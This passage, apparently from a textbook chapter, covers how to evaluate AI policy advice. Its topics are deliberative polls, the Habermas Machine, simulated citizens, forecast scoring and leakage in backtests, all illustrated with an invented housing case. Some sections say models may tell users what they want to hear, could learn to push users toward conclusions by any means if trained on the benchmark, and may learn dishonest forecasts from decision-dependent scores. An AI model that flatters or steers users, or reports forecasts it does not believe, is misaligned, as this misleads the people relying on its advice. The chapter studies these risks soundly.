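A citizens' assembly also starts with a small, randomly selected group meant to represent the public, and its members usually hear expert testimony. But they work towards joint recommendations, and the facilitators have to summarise the discussion along the way. France, Canada and Iceland have used large assemblies to make important national decisions. An evaluator can compare a deliberative poll's numbers directly with other survey results. An assembly's report is harder to use, because somebody has to judge how well an AI system's advice fits the text.

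### DeliberationBench

Hewitt and colleagues used four deliberative polls to judge how AI models influence the people who talk to them. A chatbot that explains a complicated policy may change someone's mind for good reasons, so they did not assume that persuasion is bad. They proposed that influence is more likely to be benign if it moves opinion in the same direction as deliberation does.

| Earlier deliberative poll | Participants | Proposals used | Subjects |
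|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | 9 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | 12 | Emission targets and energy sources |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | 8 | Ranked-choice voting and how easy it should be to vote |
| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | 36 | How chatbots should behave |

The 65 proposals covered 12 topics. They included a grant of $1,000 a month for every adult, new nuclear plants, and chatbots that are as humanlike as possible. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals in their topic before and after talking to the model. About three-quarters of participants discussed the topic, for ten minutes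 on average. The rest, a control group, talked to the model about travel.

The study needed a control group because people may change their answers simply by thinking about a question twice. Also, more than half of the proposals were about chatbots, and talking to a chatbot about anything, even beaches, could change someone's opinion of chatbots.

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the change in average rating from before to after the conversation with the change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support through deliberation also tended to gain it through conversations with the models. Chance alone would rarely produce associations this strong (p = 0.02 for the America in One Room proposals and p = 0.01 for the Meta ones).

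The control group showed no significant association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that the association in the other group came from discussing the topic. But the control group was about a third as large, so its averages were noisier and a weak association would have been harder to detect.

The six models had very similar effects on opinion, though people liked some much more than others. Participants found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these qualities. User ratings therefore seem to be a poor guide to how a model changes people's views.

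### Similar shifts from different processes

Opinions can shift in the same direction on average while people move further apart. Hewitt and colleagues checked for this by measuring the spread of opinion and the gap between the two main parties, on scales from 0 to 10.

| Change from before to after | Deliberative polls | Conversations with models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of opinions | −0.13 | +0.11 (America in One Room) and +0.10 (Meta) |
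| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Deliberation brought people's views closer together, but talking to a model did not. The spread of views increased by a statistically significant amount after people talked to a model, but not by significantly more than in the control group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused the increase. The partisan gap did not change significantly (p = 0.71).

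The invented city shows how this can happen. Suppose five residents give rule A a 4 and five give it a 6, for an average of 5. After a day of deliberation, all ten give it a 6. If they had talked to a chatbot instead, the five doubters might have dropped to 3 and the five supporters risen to 9. The average rises from 5 to 6 in both cases, so the two would match exactly if we compared only average shifts, even though the chatbot would have left the residents more divided than before.

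Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views are less likely to do. Their study did not test this explanation.

Even a match on every measure would not show that the models change minds in the way deliberation does. Participants in a deliberative poll hear reasons from opponents and from experts who contradict one another. A model could produce the same shifts with selective facts, flattery or a confident tone. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms may be very different and warn against using the benchmark as a target for training. If a developer rewarded a model for reproducing the recorded shifts, the model could learn to push users towards particular conclusions by whatever means worked, and a high score would then be no evidence that users had thought for themselves.

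A model's answers can also differ from a poll's results for good reasons. For example, the model might give users a relevant fact that the organisers left out of the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one, and they consider those that benefit the model's maker especially worrying.

### The Habermas Machine

Some researchers have tried to speed up deliberation by having an AI system write a statement that a whole group can endorse. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) present in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind. They named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

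In a group of about five people, each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combines these predictions to select the best ones. The participants then rank the selected statements themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft new versions, which the participants rank again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the participants never talk to one another.

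The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as a mediator and wrote competing statements, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

Tessler and colleagues also measured how divided each group was. If 80% of a group agrees with a position and 20% disagrees, its "group agreement" is the difference, 60 percentage points. Group agreement rose by about eight points on average after deliberation with the AI system, but it did not rise when participants only read and rated one another's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, views also converged when the human mediator's statement had won, so the convergence may be due more to the procedure than to the AI system.

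A mediator could produce agreement by ignoring the minority, so the researchers estimated how much weight each statement gave to minority opinions. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants still moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

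The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who resembled the British population in age, ethnicity and other respects. They discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. But the participants heard no expert testimony, which is the step that is supposed to make public judgement informed.

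### Agreement and quality

An evaluator could ask a group of residents to produce a statement with such a system and then score housing memos by how well they match it. But a statement may win wide agreement because it is vague. Nearly everyone in the invented city could endorse the sentence "We should help those in greatest need, use our homes well and respect people who have waited", but the council could not use it to decide whether to give the last place to P, Q or R. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that maximising endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements, although the statements from the small groups were informative.

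People can also agree on something false. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. A group of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

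Other critics doubt that deliberation should aim for consensus at all. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, examines the machine against Habermas's own theory. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument as being that Habermas did not hold that deliberation should be structured to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design overvalues agreement and reduces participants to writing and rating opinions in private. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, also criticise the wider hope that technology can repair democratic processes.

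Participants may also endorse a statement because they trust the machine. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this possibility in a letter to *Science*, which MINT Research summarises in *Letter in Science (2025)*. They argue that people may have thought the system was objective because they misunderstood design choices such as its ranking method. Participants in the 2024 experiments knew that an algorithm had written the group statements.

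The machine's developers reply that people can find common ground without all holding the same view. A statement can record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. In the invented city, residents might agree that officials should publish the scoring rules but disagree about whether waiting time should count. Such a statement would be a better target for evaluation than a vague compromise, because the evaluator could check whether a memo identifies the same dispute and presents both sides.

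### Unequal voices and the organisers' influence

Fishkin describes a trilemma in which mass participation, political equality and thoughtful deliberation are hard to achieve together. Elections achieve participation and equality, while deliberative polls achieve equality and deliberation. Even in a small group, some people have more time, confidence or practice at arguing than others. Random sampling and good moderators help. Tessler and colleagues report that participants on Stanford's online platform rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one.

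Private writing protects people from social pressure, but it favours those who write well. The Habermas Machine also predicts each person's preferences from a paragraph of text. Tessler and colleagues note that language models may do this less accurately for people who do not normally communicate in standard English, which would give them less influence on the result.

Minority views may also fare worse as groups grow. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarised up to 300 opinions on each of ten questions, and up to 1,000 in a closer study of two questions. An automatic grader rated the summaries as less representative of people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them. The gap reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question about tariffs, and was about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. Randomly chosen groups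 differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gap. The grader was trained on 3,600 human evaluations, but its scores correlated only moderately (about 0.48) with another 900, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Participants' submissions can also distort consensus statements written by AI, a risk that Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

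Organisers influence the result before anyone speaks by choosing the questions, the experts and the contents of the briefing. Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can make these choices neutrally. For the Habermas Machine, a language model generated the questions from a few examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that this lets the AI system and its designers set the political agenda. Public consultations about AI raise a similar concern. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design such consultations, and Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions.

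In the housing case, a briefing that describes only rules A, B and C will make residents less likely to think of a lottery. The organisers can reduce their influence by having supporters of every rule review the briefing and by letting residents add options. They could also divide the panel in half at random and give each half a briefing written by a different team. If the halves reached different verdicts, the council would know that the briefing mattered.

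### Real costs and simulated citizens

Deliberation takes a lot of participants' time, and organisers have to pay for recruitment, moderators and experts. AI mediation makes part of this cheaper, but as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Another way to save money is to have a language model play the citizens.

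Wali and Tayyab tested whether simulated citizens change their minds as real ones do. They gave five models the demographic profiles of participants in America in One Room, such as age, party and income, and had the models answer survey questions with and without a policy briefing. The largest failures they report were on five questions measuring hostility toward supporters of the opposing party.

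| Who answered | Average shift on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

The simulated citizens became more hostile, hardly changed, or softened about five to seven times as much as the real ones. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5.1 would have concluded that balanced information makes people more hostile to each other.

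The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because the real participants also talked to one another and questioned experts. Another of the study's results is harder to explain this way. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on non-political subjects such as pasta and chess, the citizens simulated by GPT-5.1 and by Gemini both became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the shift among real people after a full deliberation. Newer models may do better, but Wali and Tayyab recommend checking any model against a small real poll first, so the city would still have to recruit some residents.

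A city could try to save money by using results from elsewhere. Hewitt and colleagues caution that their findings apply only to the United States and that old polls become invalid as circumstances change, which is why they left out immigration. Another city's verdict on supportive housing would reflect its own rents, shelters and waiting list.

Only the panel's participants learn from the briefing and discussion, so other residents of the city may reject a conclusion they would have accepted had they taken part. A fair process gives people a reason to take the panel's verdict seriously, but it doesn't guarantee a wise one. Tessler and colleagues cite findings that citizens' assemblies can lead to better or worse decisions and can bring opinions together or drive them apart.

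### A panel of residents for the housing memo

Suppose the invented city has 200,000 residents, 400 of them housing applicants, and the evaluator draws a random sample of 200. The sample will contain an average of 200 × 400 / 200,000 = 0.4 applicants, so the panel will quite likely include none of the people who most need the homes. The evaluator should recruit a separate group of perhaps 30 applicants, mix them into the discussions and report their answers separately.

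The 200 residents rate the three rules, go through the deliberative poll and rate the rules again. They do not see the AI system's memo until the end, because it could influence the verdict the evaluator wants to compare it with. A second random sample of 200 residents only reads the memo, which recommends rule B. A third sample, the control group, reads something unrelated, and its ratings hardly change.

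| Rule | Average rating before | Shift after deliberation | Shift after reading the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, vulnerability | 5.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| B, expected benefit | 5.4 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| C, waiting time | 6.1 | −1.3 | −1.2 |

Hewitt and colleagues calculated a correlation over dozens of proposals, but three rules are too few for a meaningful one, so the evaluator has to look at each rule. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error is 2.5 / √200, or about 0.18, for an average over 200 people and about 0.25 for the difference between two such averages. The two samples differ by 1.0 on rule A and 1.2 on rule B, at least four times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference of 0.1 on rule C is smaller than the standard error, so it is not evidence that the samples really differ.

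Residents turned against waiting time both after deliberating and after reading the memo, but they moved to rule A after deliberating and to rule B after reading the memo. The evaluator should compare the memo with the briefing. The memo may have included too little about what happens to applicants like P if they stay homeless. Or the briefing may have left out the evidence that applicants like Q gain more from a place, in which case the memo's readers were better informed than the panel.

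The residents who deliberated can help settle this by reading the memo and saying what it left out and whether it fairly describes the rule they oppose. If supporters of rule A think it states their case well, the memo can be good decision support even though they reject its recommendation. If they say it misrepresents them, even a council that agrees with the recommendation has a reason to distrust the memo.

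Suppose that after deliberation 110 of the 200 residents put rule A first, 60 put rule B first and 30 put rule C first, while most of the 30 applicants prefer rule C. The evaluator can tell the council that the memo's recommendation differs from what most residents wanted after studying the problem, and that most applicants wanted a third rule. These numbers do not prove the recommendation wrong. The council also has to decide how much weight to give the applicants' view, which is a further value judgement.

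The panel also has to take the forecasts on trust. If the forecast is that 85 of 100 tenants will still have a home in two years under rule B, but the true figure is 60, the residents will have compared the rules using an inaccurate forecast, however fair their discussion was.

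## Checking advice against what happened

The forecast that 85 of the 100 tenants will still have a home in two years is the easiest part of the memo to check, because someone can count how many do when the two years are up. Most predictions in policy memos are harder to check because they leave out the date, the number or both. Almost any result would fit a prediction such as "Rule B will improve housing stability".

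### Turning a memo into forecasts

The evaluator can rewrite each prediction as a question with a date and a resolution rule, which states who will settle the answer and from which records.

| Sentence in the memo | Question the evaluator can score |
|---|---|
| "Rule B will keep people housed." | If the council adopts B in March 2027, will at least 85 of the 100 tenants have a home in March 2029, according to the department's records? |
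| "Hospital costs will fall." | If the council adopts A, will the tenants' emergency admissions fall by at least 20% in the first year, according to the hospital? |
| "Applicants will exaggerate their troubles." | If the council adopts A, will new applicants' average vulnerability score rise by more than one point within a year? |

Even a precise question can fail to test the claim behind it. In the third example, scores may rise because people are arriving in worse health. Resolution rules must also cover awkward cases, such as a tenant who dies or moves in with a sister. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) notes that the betting platform Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and that one automated method of settling questions made mistakes in 1% to 5% of cases.

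The AI system then gives each question a probability, using only information from before the council's vote. The evaluator stores the answers until the dates arrive, scores them, and works out what simpler forecasters would have scored on the same questions.

### The Brier score

The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome y:

Brier score = (f − y)²

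The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the system gives a tenant a 0.7 chance of still having a home in two years. If the tenant still has one then, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If not, it is 0.7² = 0.49. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The Brier score has this property. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f, the expected score is

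p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 therefore expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for exaggerating to 0.9. Counting how often a forecast is on the right side of 50% doesn't discourage exaggeration, because 0.51 and 0.99 get the same credit.

A Brier score means little without a comparison. If 85% of tenants in similar programmes keep their homes, a forecaster who says 0.85 for everybody can expect to score 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13. An AI system that scores 0.13 has done no better than using that base rate. The same forecast for everybody would also be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given an 85% chance happen 85% of the time, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between applicants P and Q.

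Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable either. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who answers all the rare-event questions perfectly but does no better than the base rate on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. One who only matches the base rate on the rare events but improves the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 and looks better. Paleka and colleagues recommend also reporting calibration and the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

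The evaluator also needs many outcomes. Suppose each of 100 tenants has a 0.85 chance of keeping their home, and one forecaster says 0.85 for everybody while another says 0.75. The second will score better whenever fewer than 80 tenants keep their homes, which happens by luck about 7% of the time if the outcomes are independent. They are probably not independent, since one rise in rents could affect everyone. Shared causes also reward gambling. If ten systems enter a contest and one forecasts as if a rent freeze were certain, it may well win if the freeze passes, even though a more cautious system would be the safer adviser.

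### Experts, superforecasters and AI systems

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made the comparison with simple baselines famous. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group, they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later led the winning team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. A small group of their thousands of volunteers, the "superforecasters", were consistently more accurate than the rest. Most of the tournament's questions resolved within a year, so its results are weaker evidence about forecasts over two years or more.

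Superforecasters became the usual human standard for AI forecasting. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI systems about events that have not happened yet. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for questions the superforecasters never saw.

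A contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with more recent human forecasts, supports the same conclusion. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

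It is less clear how much of this skill would carry over to a housing memo. ForecastBench's market questions come with the market price, and a system can do well by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting the price unchanged would score 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters scored about five points higher than copying would, so both probably did more than repeat the price. A system that owes its rank to market prices would have none to copy for the housing memo, because no market quotes a price on tenancies in the invented city.

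### When the model already knows the answer

Few councils will wait two years to find out whether an adviser gives good advice. Evaluators can instead run a backtest, in which they ask the system about a past decision as if it had not happened yet. The city could give the system the files of 120 people it housed in 2021 and ask which of them still had a home in 2023. The danger is leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the system.

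The simplest way for a model to learn the outcome is from its training data. If a newspaper reported in 2023 that half the tenants had left, the article may have been used to train a model in 2025. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that cleaning the test data cannot remove what a model has already learned. The test data can also reveal the outcome, for example if the department later added a tenant's moving-out date to the 2021 file, so the evaluator has to reconstruct each file as it stood on the day of the decision.

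Search engines can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with the results restricted to dates before 2020. The results concentrated on American politics, although few people would have linked that date with politics before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Including a question in a test can also give away its answer. Someone in 2025 who knows that an evaluator already has the answer to "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" can work out that it is no, because a yes could not have been known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. In one published set of questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial once the forecaster knew they had resolved.

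Evaluators often try to avoid leakage by using only events after a model's training cutoff, but stated cutoff dates are unreliable. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. They acknowledge that the model might have guessed. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

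The standard check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff and treats a drop as a warning. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the answers could have been in the training data, yet four of the five models appeared contaminated because they did better on the earlier questions. Training data is more informative about the months just after the cutoff than about later ones, so a model can do better on earlier questions without leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that an evaluator cannot distinguish this advantage from leakage using only forecasts and outcomes, however many questions the evaluator adds.

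Even a little leakage can distort a score badly. Zhang and Stadie model a leaked forecast as the honest forecast moved a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so the Brier score falls to (1 − w)² of its honest value. For example, if a model's honest forecast gives a tenant a 0.6 chance of keeping a home, and the tenant keeps it, the score is 0.16. If a vague memory that the programme went well moves the forecast halfway to 1, to 0.8, the score improves to 0.04, a quarter of its honest value.

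To measure leakage, the evaluator needs something from outside the backtest. One option is a reliable cutoff date, since real skill should fade gradually while leakage stops abruptly. Another is an older model whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose the tested model's average error rises by 0.05 across its cutoff, and the older model's rises by 0.03 over the same dates. The estimated leakage is the difference, 0.02, assuming both models' real skill fades at the same rate. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found a clear sign of leakage in one frontier model. They found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five others that had done better on earlier questions.

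The city has an advantage here because its tenancy files are private. But a model with information about what happened to local rents in 2022 still has an unfair clue about who kept a home.

### Forecasts about options nobody chose

Nearly every useful sentence in the housing memo is a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if the council chooses a given option. If the council adopts option A, the forecasts for B and C can never be checked.

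The forecasts that can be checked are not a fair sample of all the forecasts, because they cover only the options people chose. Suppose 80 tenants would keep their homes under either option A or option B, and the system forecasts 75 for A and 85 for B. A council that cares most about tenants keeping their homes picks B, finds that 80 do, and concludes that the system is too optimistic. The forecast for A was too pessimistic by the same amount, but the council can't see this because it never tried A.

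Scoring experts only on the chosen option can also reward them for lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that must invest in solar or wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert to report believes solar's chance is only 1/3 and agrees about wind. The company rewards experts for improving on the previous forecast, but only for the option it chooses. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind and pays nothing, because the expert hasn't improved the wind forecast. If the expert falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

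Language models have this problem when developers train them on such scores, because training reinforces whatever reports earn more.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts bet on the results of each option and the decision-maker uses the prices to help choose. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proposes preventing dishonest forecasts by choosing at random, with every option given some chance, and dividing each score by the chance the option had of being chosen.

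| Rule | Chance of selection | Weight on the score | Chance × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1.43 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

The forecast for C counts only one time in ten, but when it does, it gets ten times the weight. On average, a forecaster therefore gains as much from improving the forecast for C as from improving the one for A, and gains nothing by trying to influence which option is chosen. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters don't need to know each option's probability of being chosen, as long as they trust that none is zero.

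The method fails if any rule has no chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about rule C, which the council will never choose, any given report would earn them both the same score, so no scoring rule can make each expert strictly better off reporting their own belief about C. Very small probabilities also cause problems. A rule with a 1% chance gets a weight of 100, so a single outcome can outweigh all the others, and the most the organiser could have to pay grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

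A council that used the table would have to adopt C one time in ten, even if C were the most harmful option in every forecast. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) calls this an inefficiency, and *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) mentions construction projects and loans as decisions where it is a hurdle. Council members would have to tell 300 people that a random number had settled the policy. They would also make the choice only once, and weights that work on average are little guide to a single draw.

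Randomising among applicants may be easier to defend than randomising among rules. Suppose 70 places go to clear cases and 130 applicants tie for the other 30. A city lottery would give each of them a 23% chance of a place. Forecasts of how applicants would do with a place could then be checked against the winners' outcomes, and forecasts of how they would do without one against the losers'. The weights would be about 4.3 for winners and 1.3 for losers. This would test the system's forecasts for people near the cutoff, but not for those at the top of the list.

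Chen and colleagues also consider a method that requires no randomness, in which one expert recommends an option and receives a reward that depends on the result. The decision-maker then has to specify how good each result would be, and the nurse and the budget officer disagree about that. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* suggests scoring forecasts of something that can be observed whatever the decision-maker chooses. For rule B, this might be the number of lasting tenancies in another city that already uses the rule, if the two cities are similar enough.

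A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Alexander gives the example of a forecast that the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The forecast could be right because a bad economy helps them win, even if their policies do no damage. Similarly, tenants might do well "if the council adopts B" because councils tend to adopt B when rents are falling. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Its researchers now plan to test causal forecasts on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

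### Scoring without outcomes

When the outcome will never be known, an evaluator can score forecasters against one another. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the median forecast of another group working on the same question. If the groups can't communicate, and each expects the other to work carefully, a forecaster's best guess at the other group's answer is usually their own honest estimate. The researchers used the method to estimate how different Covid-19 policies would affect deaths, including policies that governments might never adopt.

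The method assumes that the truth is the easiest thing to agree on. Human forecasters might instead converge on conventional wisdom that they all privately doubt. Language models trained on much the same text could agree because they share a mistake, and two copies of one model would agree almost automatically.

Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) takes a different approach. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn a bonus:

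bonus = log(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions, and people earn a separate reward for predicting well. Suppose the city asks 100 caseworkers whether B would have kept more people housed than A. Forty say yes, but the predicted share was 25%. With natural logarithms, each caseworker who said yes earns log(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, and each who said no earns log(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22.

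Respondents can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. A caseworker who believes in B will expect that view to be more common than doubters predict, and so will expect "yes" to earn the bonus. The proof assumes many respondents who start from the same background beliefs, draw this kind of inference and do not collude. Even then, the bonus rewards sincerity and cannot show whether the 40 caseworkers are right.

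### Predicting laws and group decisions

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested language models on policy in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, using PolicyCast, a dataset they built from 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. In one test, models predicted whether each of 99 bills would pass. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a method predicts correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

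| What the prediction used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill was a US federal one | 0.86 |
| A model reading the bill's text | 0.80 |
| A model that also had dated earlier events | 0.89 |
| Several model agents whose views were combined | 0.96 |

The first row shows that one fact about each bill predicted its outcome better than a model reading the whole text, which makes the model's 0.80 less impressive. The 0.96 is doubtful because 64% of the bills had been decided before the models' training ended. Le and colleagues do not treat it as a controlled forecasting test.

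PolicyCast also tests how well models predict whom each policy will help or harm. A small model trained on earlier cases did this much better than larger models working from instructions alone. But the correct answers are analysts' judgments, not outcomes such as a bill passing. For one set of 34 stakeholder roles, such as chipmakers, a language model extracted the answers from experts' published assessments. A system that scores well has therefore learned to anticipate what analysts will say about a policy. The score doesn't measure whether the policy helped anybody, which may depend on what counts as help.

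A city might also want to know how people will react to a proposal before trying it. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o play the participants in three published experiments on foreign policy. One tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost rather than lives saved. In some groups members decided as equals, and in others a leader decided after hearing advisers. The simulated groups reacted in the same direction as the human groups in five of six comparisons.

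Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the group result alone is only modest evidence, although the simulations also matched all three experiments on individuals. The original results appeared in 2022, before GPT-4o's cutoff, so its training data may have included accounts of them. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. The city could likewise use them to decide which version of a pilot to run, but not to forecast the size of its effect.

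### Good decisions with bad results

People tend to judge a decision by its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to volunteers, who rated the same decision as better when it turned out well. The volunteers knew everything the decision-maker had known, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the reasoning from the result.

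The housing department should expect the same treatment. Suppose it gives places to ten applicants like Q, each with a 90% chance of keeping a home. The chance that at least one will lose their home is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A council member can then point to an empty flat and an applicant like P who is still on the street, and blame whoever wrote the memo. Luck can also make a memo look better than it was, for example when a careless forecast comes true because rents fell.

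To limit this bias, the evaluator can save the memo with the evidence available at the time and ask some graders to judge its reasoning before they learn the result. The evaluator also needs enough outcomes to tell forecasting error from luck. Losing one home out of ten matches the forecast. Losing five would happen by chance only about once in 600 times if the cases were independent, so the evaluator should look for a bad forecast or a shared cause that the memo missed. For a wicked problem, even a large count of outcomes is provisional because the effects have no natural end date.

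### Why accurate forecasts do not vouch for goals

Suppose an AI system has forecast hundreds of tenancies in the city, with no leakage, and its average score is 0.10, which is better than the 0.13 the base rate would have scored. The department has good reason to rely on the system's next forecast of the same kind, as long as the applicants and the housing market stay much the same. It has less reason to rely on the system's forecasts of crime or hospital costs, which need to be scored separately.

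The system's recommendation combines those forecasts with a goal. It follows rule B and recommends Q for the last place. A second system could give exactly the same probabilities for everybody but follow rule A and recommend P. The two systems would have identical Brier scores every year, because the formula contains only the forecast and the outcome. The score therefore cannot be evidence that one goal is better.

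Accurate forecasts can help a council decide which goals to pursue, because many goals are means to something else. If a council wants a shorter waiting list in order to prevent deaths, and the system correctly forecasts that a shorter list will prevent none, the council should drop that goal. But the forecast settles the question only because the council already wants to prevent deaths. If the budget officer replies that lasting homes for more people matter more than preventing a few deaths, the forecast can't settle that disagreement. A defender of the system would therefore be only partly right to argue that accurate forecasting reflects an understanding of homelessness, and that an adviser who understands a problem will also see what matters in it.

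Goals can also influence which outcomes a memo forecasts. A memo that predicts tenancies under each rule but omits deaths among the people turned away will favour B even if all its numbers prove correct. The Brier score measures only the forecasts that were made, so it does not penalise the omission. The evaluator can reduce this risk by letting the nurse, the budget officer and the applicants write some of the questions before the system answers any. The man who has waited six years might ask how many people in his position will die or leave the city before their turn comes.

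## Aggregating stakeholders' preferences

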